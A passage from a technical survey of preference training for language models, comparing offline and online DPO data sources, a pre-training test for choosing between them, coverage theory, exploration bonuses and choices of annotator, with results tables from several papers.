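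| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.23 |
| Phi-2 after a round on the dataset | +0.5 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| Phi-2 after a round on its own responses | +1.5 | +1.3 | 0.23 |

Llama-3 learned about three times as much from its own responses as from the dataset. Zephyr did better with the dataset at first, but after one round of training on it, the model's own responses became four times as effective. Zephyr reached 33.3% with the dataset in the first round and its own responses in the second, but only 19.2% with its own responses in both rounds.

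The evidence that Phi-2's own responses harmed it is weaker. The losses occurred with two of the three starting points, and all of Phi-2's win rates were between 4% and 7%. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a change of about one percentage point could easily be noise.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages, preference injection and preference fine-tuning. During preference injection, the model rarely writes a good response, so comparing its own responses shows little about what the annotator likes, and it needs varied examples from other sources. During preference fine-tuning, the model writes good responses often enough to learn from them, and the quality of the data matters more than its variety.

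To separate the effect of variety from the effect of which model wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on a third dataset, written entirely by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Training the SFT model on these pairs gained 5.4 points, about the same as training on Zephyr's own responses and less than half the gain from UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, training on these pairs added 8.6 points, while more UltraFeedback data added only 3.0. So another model's responses don't automatically help a weak policy, and the variety of UltraFeedback seems to have mattered.

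This result comes from one model and one pair of datasets. It is also unclear how much Zephyr gained in the later stage from training on its own responses. Training on them gave a length-corrected win rate 4 points higher than training on Llama-3's, but without the correction both win rates were about 37%.

### A cheap test before training

The last column of the table comes from what Sun and colleagues call the boundary measurement algorithm. It takes three steps:

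1. For each prompt, take two responses from the current policy and the dataset's two responses.
2. Have the annotator compare each of the policy's responses with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons.
3. Add up the wins over all prompts. Train on the dataset if its responses win more often, and on the policy's own responses otherwise.

One caption in the paper defines the score as the dataset's share of wins, but the algorithm and the results both make sense only if it is the policy's share.

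The justification starts from an imaginary ideal distribution $\pi_G$, whose probabilities reproduce the annotator's true preferences:

$$P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

The better source of training data is then the one whose ranking of responses is closer to that of $\pi_G$. Nobody can compute the dataset's ranking, because no single model wrote its responses. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. Under that assumption, a source agrees with $\pi_G$ exactly when the annotator prefers its response, so comparing the sources only requires counting how often the annotator prefers each one's response.

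With 500 prompts, the test takes only 1,000 new responses and 2,000 comparisons, and the standard error of the score is at most about 2 percentage points. Sun and colleagues added two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and across all five models and their starting points the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. In four of the 15, however, the two sources ended within a point of each other. The test picked the wrong source for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's own responses won 58% of the comparisons, but the dataset produced the larger gain.

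With the SLiC loss in place of DPO, the test was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama-3's own responses won 66% of comparisons after a round of training on the dataset, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%, so a good score on the test does not guarantee a stable run.

Another weakness is that the test measures only which responses the annotator prefers. It doesn't measure variety, which is very important for weak models according to the two-stage account, or how far the dataset is from anything the policy would write. Both can matter when all the dataset's responses come from a single strong model.

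### When a much stronger model writes the responses

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from either the policy or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far larger model. The reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the preference pair.

A version of Mistral-7B that had only had SFT did clearly better with Qwen's responses than with its own, as the two-stage account predicts. This was not true of finished chat models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with its own responses and 46.9% with Qwen's. Gemma-2-9B reached 68.4% with its own responses and 65.8% with Qwen's, but only 57.2% with those of Athene-70B, another strong model.

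The boundary test would probably have given the wrong answer here. ArmoRM scored Qwen's responses higher on average than those of either chat model, so Qwen's would likely have won most of the comparisons. The better explanation is that Qwen's responses were too unfamiliar to the policy. Wang and colleagues measure this with a consistency weight, which compares the probability the policy gives each token with the probabilities it typically gives the tokens it generates itself. The weight was 0.91 for Gemma's own responses and 0.54 for Qwen's.

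Their method, InCo-DPO, tries to get some of the strong model's quality while keeping responses familiar to the policy. The strong model writes only the first few tokens (2, 4 or 8), and the policy continues at a slightly lower temperature. In one of their examples, the policy refused to describe a specific event when asked for one, but answered in detail when the response began with "A few years ago". Gemma's consistency weight hardly changed, at 0.90, while the average reward rose almost to Qwen's level.

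With this data, Gemma reached 71.9% and Llama-3 50.6%, gains of 3.5 and 2.5 points over training on their own responses. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for good settings for InCo-DPO but used another paper's recommended settings for the comparison runs.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, look at quality from the theoretical side. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen responses in a dataset and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

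$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This holds whether or not the Bradley-Terry model fits the data. DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen ones than among the rejected ones. If good responses don't appear in the data, the loss doesn't directly raise their probability.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and their experiments support this. Better chosen responses consistently led to better policies when the rejected ones were fixed, while changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference when the chosen ones were fixed. Results also improved when both responses got better and the gap between them stayed the same.

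They also suggest that a policy can't be expected to do much better than its chosen responses. The formula supports this when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because the policy then copies the chosen distribution. At a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. A response only 1.2 times as common among the chosen as among the rejected becomes about six times as likely, so the policy can do much better than the average chosen response.

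The formula may also help explain why the dataset of Tang and colleagues failed, in which a strong model wrote both responses. When the same model writes both, most of what makes its writing good appears in both $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ and cancels out. The policy being trained learns which of the strong model's responses are better, but is only weakly trained to write like the strong model. This can't be the full explanation, because Qwen wrote both responses in the pairs that helped Mistral.

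### Different tasks, and mixed data

The best source of responses also seems to depend on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, using the same large reward model to label both. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the model's own responses gave a win rate 5.7 points higher for mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher for coding, but 2.9 points lower for creative writing and 3.3 points lower for personal recommendations.

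This pattern makes sense because a request for a story, unlike a mathematics problem, has many good answers, including some that only other models would supply. But each category contains only some of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so the losses of about 3 points are weak evidence.

Over the whole benchmark, the two sources were almost level, which is hard to square with the threefold difference that Sun and colleagues found. The table compares results for similar Llama models, all as length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

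| Study | Before training | Other models' responses | Own responses | Author of the other responses | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, first round | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | UltraFeedback's mix of models | PairRM |
| Li and Khashabi | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | UltraFeedback's mix of models | Skywork-Reward-27B |
| Wang and colleagues | 22.6% | 46.9% | 48.1% | Qwen2.5-72B | ArmoRM |

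The studies' settings differ in too many ways to say what caused the differences in their results. Still, the differences between studies are much larger than most of the differences within them. A developer who uses fresh responses but chooses a poor annotator or a poor way of selecting pairs could easily get worse results than a careful offline run would give.

Li and Khashabi propose SimpleMix, which draws half its data from the dataset and half from the policy and leaves DPO unchanged. For the same total number of pairs, it reached 29.4% with Llama-3.1, against 27.9% and 27.3% for the two sources used separately. The gain was larger for the Tülu 3 SFT model, which had had less training and reached 20.6%, against 14.2% and 15.2%. An equal split worked better than other ratios, and keeping only the best 40% of the dataset's pairs before mixing improved results further.

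Variety alone doesn't explain the mixture's benefit. Li and Khashabi tried to make the policy's own responses more varied by raising the temperature or asking for a different answer each time. Both methods lowered the quality of the responses and gave worse results than the mixture.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward model

Iterative DPO usually trains a separate reward model, while offline DPO relies on the policy's implicit rewards. Zhang, Zhou and Cai point to this difference between online and offline training in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, whereas the discussion above focuses mainly on which model generated the responses.

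Their controlled experiment resembles that of Tang and colleagues. A golden reward model labelled a set of Anthropic's conversations, which contained 4,700 training prompts. For offline DPO, they trained a policy, Pythia-2.8B, directly on these labels. For iterative DPO, they first trained a reward model on the same labels, starting from the same SFT model as the policy. They then ran three rounds, each with a third of the prompts. In each round the policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst.

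They also ran versions that change only the labels. In one, the policy's implicit rewards replaced the reward model in the iterative run. In another, called DP3O, training stayed offline but used the reward model's probabilities. The win rates average the comparisons with the SFT model and with the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | Responses | Source of the training signal | Win rate | Training time |
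|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Dataset | Dataset labels | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | Dataset | Dataset labels and reward model's probabilities | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, self-labelled | Fresh | Policy's implicit rewards | 66.8% | not given |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh | Reward model's choices | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | Fresh | Reward model's probabilities | 74.3% | not given |

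Going from offline DPO to the self-labelled run adds 3.5 points without a reward model, and replacing the policy's labels with the reward model's adds another 5.9. If the reward model is added first, DP3O adds 4.7 points on the old responses, and moving to fresh ones adds another 6.3. The reward model and fresh responses both help, but how much each contributes depends on which is added first. The fresh runs also had the advantage of pairs chosen from eight responses, which makes the contribution of fresh responses harder to interpret.

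A reward model can be a better judge than the policy's implicit rewards, even when both start from the same model and learn from the same data, because it is less prone to fitting noise in the labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained both on random labels, the policy trained with DPO memorised them almost perfectly, while the reward model stayed at chance. A reward model produces one number from a single small output layer, whereas the implicit reward is a sum over the probabilities of every token, which gives it far more room to fit noise. Noise was common in the controlled experiment, where around 30% of the labels went against the response with the higher golden reward.

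DP3O makes use of this by giving DPO a softer target. Let $\hat p$ be the reward model's probability that the chosen response really is better. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -t \log \sigma(\beta h) - (1-t) \log \sigma(-\beta h), \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the method is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0$, it weights each possible label by the probability the reward model gives it, much as Phoenix-VL's online run does with its annotator's probabilities. Every tested value of $\alpha$ below 1 did better than ordinary DPO.

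Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO. In the controlled experiment, it closes half the gap to iterative DPO and takes a little over half the training time. On larger models, it improved modestly on offline DPO, raising AlpacaEval 2 scores from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. The improvement is still worthwhile for a developer who can't generate new responses.

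The results with extra noise matter more to anyone planning an online run. Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, which made the reward model nearly useless. Offline DPO fell to 37.6% and DP3O to 39.9%, but iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, and its responses lost to the SFT model's on more than four prompts out of five. Labelling fresh responses gives a bad annotator more opportunities to push the policy in the wrong direction.

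These findings are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues. In their shuffling experiment, an explicit preference model had labelled all the saved pairs, yet the offline policy still fell short of the online one on most of the datasets. Good labels are therefore not enough to make up for responses that don't come from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues show that fresh responses also lose much of their value when the labels are poor.

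The two findings about ranking accuracy can both be true because the papers measure the accuracy of different things. Tang and colleagues found that how accurately a policy ranks responses doesn't predict how well it writes them, while Zhang and colleagues found that the annotator's accuracy affects how well the policy learns to write.

### What developers of open models do

Ministral 3 and Phoenix-VL 1.5 are recent open models that trained on their own responses, in late rounds of online DPO. LLM-jp-4, a family of open models from Japan, may be another example. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes running DPO after SFT, with a separate preference dataset for each of two model sizes. Separate datasets would make sense if each one included that model's own responses, but they don't prove that it did.

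The middle course is to build the pairs from the starting model's responses. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, describes this as the typical way to build a DPO dataset. Its own pipeline samples eight responses per query from the SFT model, and a judge then sorts them into pairs. The stated reason is to keep the data close to the policy.

For developers who stay with a ready-made dataset, the choice of dataset matters. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five public datasets under identical DPO training, starting from an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B with a benchmark average of 62.9. The Tülu 3 preference data raised the average to 66.3 and UltraFeedback raised it to 64.3, while a dataset of code preferences lowered it to 60.1. The 6-point spread between best and worst is as large as many of the gains from training online.

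### A checklist

1. Check the annotator on the policy's own responses, using a few hundred pairs with labels you trust. If it is close to chance, fix it before generating any training data.
2. Run the boundary test on about 500 prompts. If the dataset's responses clearly win and come from a variety of models, train on the dataset first, then repeat the test.
3. If the policy's responses win, or the score is near 0.5, have the starting model write one batch of pairs and train on it with ordinary DPO. Start with this even if you plan to go fully online later.
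4. If one much stronger model wrote the dataset, don't rely on the test. Train briefly on each source and on an equal mixture, and compare the results on held-out prompts.
5. Lean towards the policy's own responses for mathematics and coding. For creative or personal requests, keep some good responses from other models in the mixture.
6. If you can't afford to generate responses, pick a dataset close to what the policy already writes, train a reward model on its labels, and use the reward model's probabilities as soft targets.
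7. Pay for another round of fresh responses only if the last one improved results with a judge other than the annotator.

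## Why samples from the current model can save labels

Tang and colleagues found that a labelled pair is most useful while the policy still writes responses like the two in it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) works out how many labels sampling from the current model can save, using a simplified mathematical version of a language model. Its central idea is that a good update also improves the data for the next update.

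### A rare good answer

Suppose the starting model gives the best answer to a prompt once in a thousand samples, and the annotator prefers this answer to the model's other answers two times out of three. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal policy would give the best answer about half the time, because a small $\beta$ turns a modest preference into a large change in probability.

In a batch of 10,000 pairs, only about 20 compare the best answer with another one, and the other labels contain no information about it. If the best answer wins 12 of those 20 comparisons, fitting the DPO loss multiplies the model's odds of producing it by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ and raises its probability to about 5.5%. The next 10,000 pairs, sampled from the updated model, then contain about 1,040 comparisons involving the best answer. A learner that kept sampling from the starting model would need about 520,000 pairs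 to get as many.

But the first batch has to be large enough. A batch of 1,000 pairs would contain about two useful comparisons, and the best answer has a one in nine chance of losing both. DPO would then make that answer even rarer, and later batches would probably not include it.

### From coverage to a number of labels

Kim and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient $C$. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and write $V(\pi)$ for the covariance of these features over responses sampled from $\pi$. The coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which

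$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi)$$

In other words, the features of the ideal policy's responses never vary more than $C$ times as much as those of the sampled responses, in any direction. A larger $C$ means worse coverage. In the example, the only feature is whether a response is the best answer, and its variance is $p(1-p)$:

| Probability of the best answer | Useful pairs in 10,000 | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
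| 0.1% | 20 | 250 |
| 5.5% | 1,040 | 4.8 |
| 50% (ideal policy) | 5,000 | 1 |

The general argument works in the same way. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the ideal policy's after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coefficient among all policies within distance $r$ of the ideal. If each round uses $n$ new labels, then

$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{A \cdot C(r_k)}{n}$$

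where $A$ collects the constants. A smaller error means better coverage, which makes the next error smaller again. Once $n$ is large compared with the coefficient at the largest possible starting distance $R$, every round cuts the error by at least a fixed factor. Kim and colleagues call $C(R)$ the coverage threshold, and from here on $C$ means this threshold. The number of rounds needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so online DPO needs about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ labels.

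A learner trained only on pairs from the starting policy has the same poor coverage throughout. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, its error falls no faster than $\sqrt{C/n}$ with $n$ labels, so it needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reach error $\varepsilon$. This bound applies to every offline method, including DPO, but the proof uses a starting policy chosen to be unfavourable.

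| Error $\varepsilon$ | Online overhead, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | Offline overhead, $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 100 | 43 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 10,000 | 2,170 |

The error here is a distance between parameters, and the KL divergence from the ideal policy is at most its square.

This comparison leaves out a term that matters at high precision. Online DPO also needs about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because individual labels are noisy even when coverage is perfect. Suppose $C$ is 10,000 and $R$ is 5. At an error of 0.1, online DPO needs about 23,000 labels and an offline learner needs a million. At an error of 0.01, the extra term dominates, and online DPO needs about 250,000 labels while the offline learner needs 100 million. The saving is then 400-fold, compared with 2,170-fold if the extra term is left out. These figures ignore constants, so they can't be used to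 set an annotation budget.

If $C(r)$ grows fast enough with $r$, rounds of equal size are wasteful. Under the theory, it is then better to start with a large batch while coverage is poor, use smaller batches in the middle, and end with a large batch for precision.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof rests on five main assumptions, and none of them is safe for a real language model:

- The policy has the linear softmax form $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}$, where the features $\phi$ are fixed and training changes only $\theta$. Ordinary training changes the features too. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the same form and point out that it does describe a model with every layer frozen except the last.
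- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, cite evidence against this. They prove fast convergence without the assumption, but their result counts exact updates, not labels.
- Labels are exact, meaning that the annotator picks each response with its true probability of winning. OAIF's labels, which always go to the likelier winner, break this. If the annotator's preferences are wrong, the policy converges to the wrong preferences.
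- The target is realisable, so some value of $\theta$ gives exactly the ideal policy. Otherwise, an error remains however many labels the developer buys.
- Each batch is larger than the coverage threshold. Nobody knows this threshold for a real model, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with $R$.

The theory also assumes that each round fully minimises the DPO loss on a new batch, which is much closer to iterative DPO than to OAIF's single update on 128 pairs. It helps explain why fresh samples can help, but experiments are needed to measure how many labels they save in practice.

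### What the experiments measured

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with two responses per prompt and the reward model ArmoRM as annotator. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31.97% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.26% |
| Online DPO, round 1 | 39.83% |
| Online DPO, round 2 | 43.16% |
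| Online DPO, round 3 | 45.44% |

Online DPO improved with every round and finished 4 points ahead of the offline model. The advantage was mostly in chat, since the offline model scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness (57.2% against 55.5%), and on ARC, a set of science questions (65.6% against 64.5%).

They also trained a small Pythia model to write summaries, with five runs of each method. The online version used newly labelled pairs in each of five rounds, while the offline version made five passes over the pairs from round one. The offline version levelled off early and then got worse, but it had only a fifth as many labels, so this experiment can't show that online training needs fewer. The theory predicts how many labels each method needs to reach the same quality, and neither experiment measured that.

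Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on up to 200,000 prompts, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human annotators. Their best online system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. It updated its own reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, and chose which two of sixteen responses to have labelled. Online training without this selection also did much better than offline training, but the tenfold saving was measured for the full system.

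The test conditions were favourable, because the simulated annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and also judged the final policies. Asghari and colleagues extrapolated the 1,000-fold saving at a million labels from fitted curves. The result may not hold for online DPO, because the best version they could build without a reward model improved on offline RLHF but fell well short of their online system.

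### Adding a designed set of responses

Kim and colleagues also propose a hybrid sampler that removes the dependence on $C$. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, which the developer computes before training. This distribution is a version of a G-optimal design, which statisticians use to choose measurements that minimise the largest prediction error. It includes responses that differ from the rest in a useful way, even if the policy would rarely write them.

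The fixed half gives the policy reasonable coverage after one round, and a second round brings it close to the target. This takes about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $d$ is the number of features.

SimpleMix uses the same equal split, but takes its other half from whatever responses are in a public dataset. Computing the design requires known, fixed features and a separate optimisation over all possible responses for every prompt, which is infeasible for free text. The paper's main experiments don't include the sampler.

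### Answers the model almost never gives

Fresh sampling helps only once the policy produces good answers often enough for the annotator to see them. If one response in a thousand is good, a developer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a good one at least once. If only one in a billion is good, the annotator in ordinary online DPO will almost certainly never get one to label.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a case with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model from which online DPO can stay well short of the best policy for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with one labelled pair per round. That is about 6 rounds at a $\beta$ of 0.05, but about 134,000 at 0.01. Iterative and offline DPO have the same problem.

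Sometimes a good answer is rare only because the model seldom starts it the right way. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between how often a model reaches a useful opening and how likely it is to continue well from there. The difficulty of reaching a useful opening may partly explain why InCo-DPO's borrowed openings help. Foster and colleagues prove that exploring token by token can be far more efficient than exploring whole responses, under an extra condition on the ideal policy. Small differences per token multiply over a response, so if the ideal policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the reference model does, it makes the whole response about 14,000 times as likely.

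### Exploration bonuses and XPO

An exploration bonus changes the training objective so that the policy tries responses it would otherwise neglect. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, does this with one extra term. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes the other, $\tilde y$. The annotator labels the pair, and the next policy minimises

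$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(i)} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

over all pairs collected so far. The added term makes the reference model's responses less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. The DPO loss still holds the policy to the labels it has, so the bonus has most influence where the labels leave the answer open.

The term is a form of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning. An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that its data allow. If that view is right, it gets a high reward, and if not, it learns something useful. To see the connection, rearrange the formula that gave DPO its implicit reward:

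$$\beta \log Z(x) = r(x, \tilde y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tilde y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x)}$$

The left side is the highest value the KL-penalised objective can reach for this prompt. For a given reward on $\tilde y$, a lower probability of $\tilde y$ implies a higher maximum. Lowering the probability of the reference model's responses therefore amounts to assuming that better responses exist elsewhere.

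Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable objective with a number of labels proportional to

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}} \log |\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover their responses. The bound no longer depends on the reference model's coverage, and the factor of $e^{1/(8\beta)}$ disappears. It still grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so XPO helps when initial coverage is poor but does not make high precision easier to reach.

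The full bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to remove this factor. The guarantee also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the objective, which is a more immediate problem because the bonus makes the objective non-convex even for linear softmax policies.

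### Limits on what any bonus can do

Foster and colleagues separate the cost of labels from the cost of generating responses. Exploration can keep the number of labels low even when coverage is poor, but they prove that any label-efficient algorithm must in the worst case generate about

$$\min\left\{\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

responses, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. The ratio is 500 for the one-in-a-thousand answer above and 500 million for a one-in-a-billion answer. They also prove that methods like XPO, which explore only by changing how the policy is trained, can't be both label-efficient and fast to compute in general.

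Their alternative, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the reference model and requests labels only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already labelled. It then explores by filtering further samples. This keeps the numbers of labels and samples close to the theoretical minimum, but for each answer it gives, the finished policy may also have to draw a number of samples proportional to the coverage ratio.

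*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that bonuses can lead to the wrong comparisons. VPO, a method similar to XPO, draws both responses from the current policy. In the paper's example, one response is good and two are equally bad. The bonus favours the bad responses because nobody has compared them with the good one, but VPO then mostly compares the two bad ones with each other. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best policy for exponentially many rounds.

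XPO avoids this by comparing against the reference model. But if the reference model nearly always gives a terrible response, the policy's response wins almost every time, and the labels don't show which of two good responses is better. Li and Yan suggest comparing the current policy with the previous one, so that both sides of the comparison improve. Their guarantee avoids exponential factors but grows with the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for text.

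### Whether bonuses help real models

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a Llama-3-8B model over three rounds of iterative DPO. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4% with XPO's bonus and 27.3% without it. Repeating a run with a different random seed can change such scores by 3 or 4 points, so this difference could be noise.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, retested XPO, VPO and a third early method, SELM. They prove that the bonus in its basic theoretical form has no effect under a KL penalty. Raising all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount increases the bonus but changes no preference, so the policy stays the same. The versions that people actually run contain adjustments that stop this cancellation. The authors' own bonus, GEB, makes responses that are common under the reference model less likely, and applies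 only to rejected responses. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out UltraFeedback prompts:

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three variants | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

None of the three earlier methods clearly beat plain iterative DPO on both models. GEB did slightly better, but a standard measure of variety in the sampled text barely changed, which is odd for a method meant to increase exploration.

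The gains were larger on hard mathematics, where the theory gives most reason to expect them. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving 12,000 that it rarely solved. They measured how often the trained models solved a test problem at least once in sixteen attempts. GEB raised this from 57.8% to 64.6–65.8% on OlympiadBench, and from 23.2% to 28.2–29.5% on AIME 2025. The AIME gain is only one or two of the exam's 30 problems. Counting any success in sixteen attempts also favours models with more varied answers.

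A newer method, DEPO, bases its bonus on the data already collected. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) argues that earlier bonuses depend on averages over the current policy, which are hard to estimate from few labels. Zhang reports that DEPO uses labels more efficiently than strong baselines.

For ordinary chat training, generating more responses per prompt is a simpler way to explore than adding a bonus. Xie and colleagues compared XPO, which used two responses per prompt, with a model from Dong and colleagues that learned from the best and worst of eight. The Dong model scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and XPO scored 29.4%, but XPO led by 27.2% to 23.1% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. A bonus is more worth trying when good responses appear only occasionally among a few dozen samples per prompt.

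## Choosing the annotator

The noisy-label experiment of Zhang, Zhou and Cai showed that fresh responses help only if the annotator is accurate. The policy can label its own responses, but if a developer wants an outside judge, there are four kinds to choose from:

| Annotator | What it needs | Speed | What goes wrong as the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Raters, instructions and an interface | Slow, so labels arrive in rounds | Better responses are harder to tell apart |
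| Fixed reward model | A set of preference pairs and one training run | Very fast, one pass per response | It has to score responses unlike those it learned from |
| Refreshed reward model | The same, plus new labels during the run | Very fast between refreshes | It falls behind if refreshes are rare |
| Prompted language model | A written prompt and a capable model | Slower, usually two queries per pair | Near-equal pairs bring out its biases |

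Developers often combine them, for example by using labels from people or from a prompted language model to train a reward model.

### People labelling in rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large project of this kind at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful one or, in separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. About once a week, Anthropic updated its reward models and policies with the new data and gave the crowdworkers the latest policies to talk to. Dong and colleagues name Llama 2 as another early project that improved its model in rounds.

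*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on the first policy's responses has few good examples to learn from, so its scores become unreliable when the policy starts to write well. Anthropic's weekly updates filled this gap. The updated policies wrote better responses, and crowdworkers' choices between them were used to train the next reward model to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

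People were too slow to label every batch, so the reward model supplied the scores between rounds. At a minute per comparison, one person would need more than two hours to label a single OAIF batch of 128 pairs. Guo and colleagues saw a change in behaviour after 256,000 pairs, which would take one person about two years of full-time work to label.

Human judgement doesn't become outdated as the policy changes, the way a reward model does, because people read the new responses themselves. It can also remain useful after the policy writes better than people. Crowdworkers preferred responses from Anthropic's final policy to those by professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues doubt that this would hold for real-world tasks.

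### How a fixed reward model goes stale

Guo and colleagues replaced OAIF's prompted annotator with a fixed reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels for responses collected earlier. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons, as judged by Gemini Pro, against a policy trained with PaLM 2-L labelling its responses directly. The reward model's outdated training data may not explain the whole difference, since a reward model would copy PaLM 2-L's judgement imperfectly even on responses like those it was trained on.

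In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of accuracy directly. They used artificial tasks in which a program can compute the true score, such as fitting as many words from a list as possible into a short text. They trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs and checked how often it picked the better of two responses from the current policy. On most tasks its accuracy fell as training went on, at times to about 50%, no better than guessing.

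A reward model with a high benchmark score may not suit a particular policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with 17 reward models on one starting policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Well-matched reward models raised this average to around 60, and it hardly mattered whether they scored 50% or 68% on RewardBench 2. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which were trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, often failed to improve the policy. Llama 3.1 Instruct shares a base model with Tülu 3 but was fine-tuned differently.

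Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a good one, instead of downloading the finished model. The effect isn't universal, though. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen policy with a Llama-based reward model, and its score on a chat benchmark still rose slightly, from 8.40 to 8.53 out of 10.

### Spending new labels on the reward model

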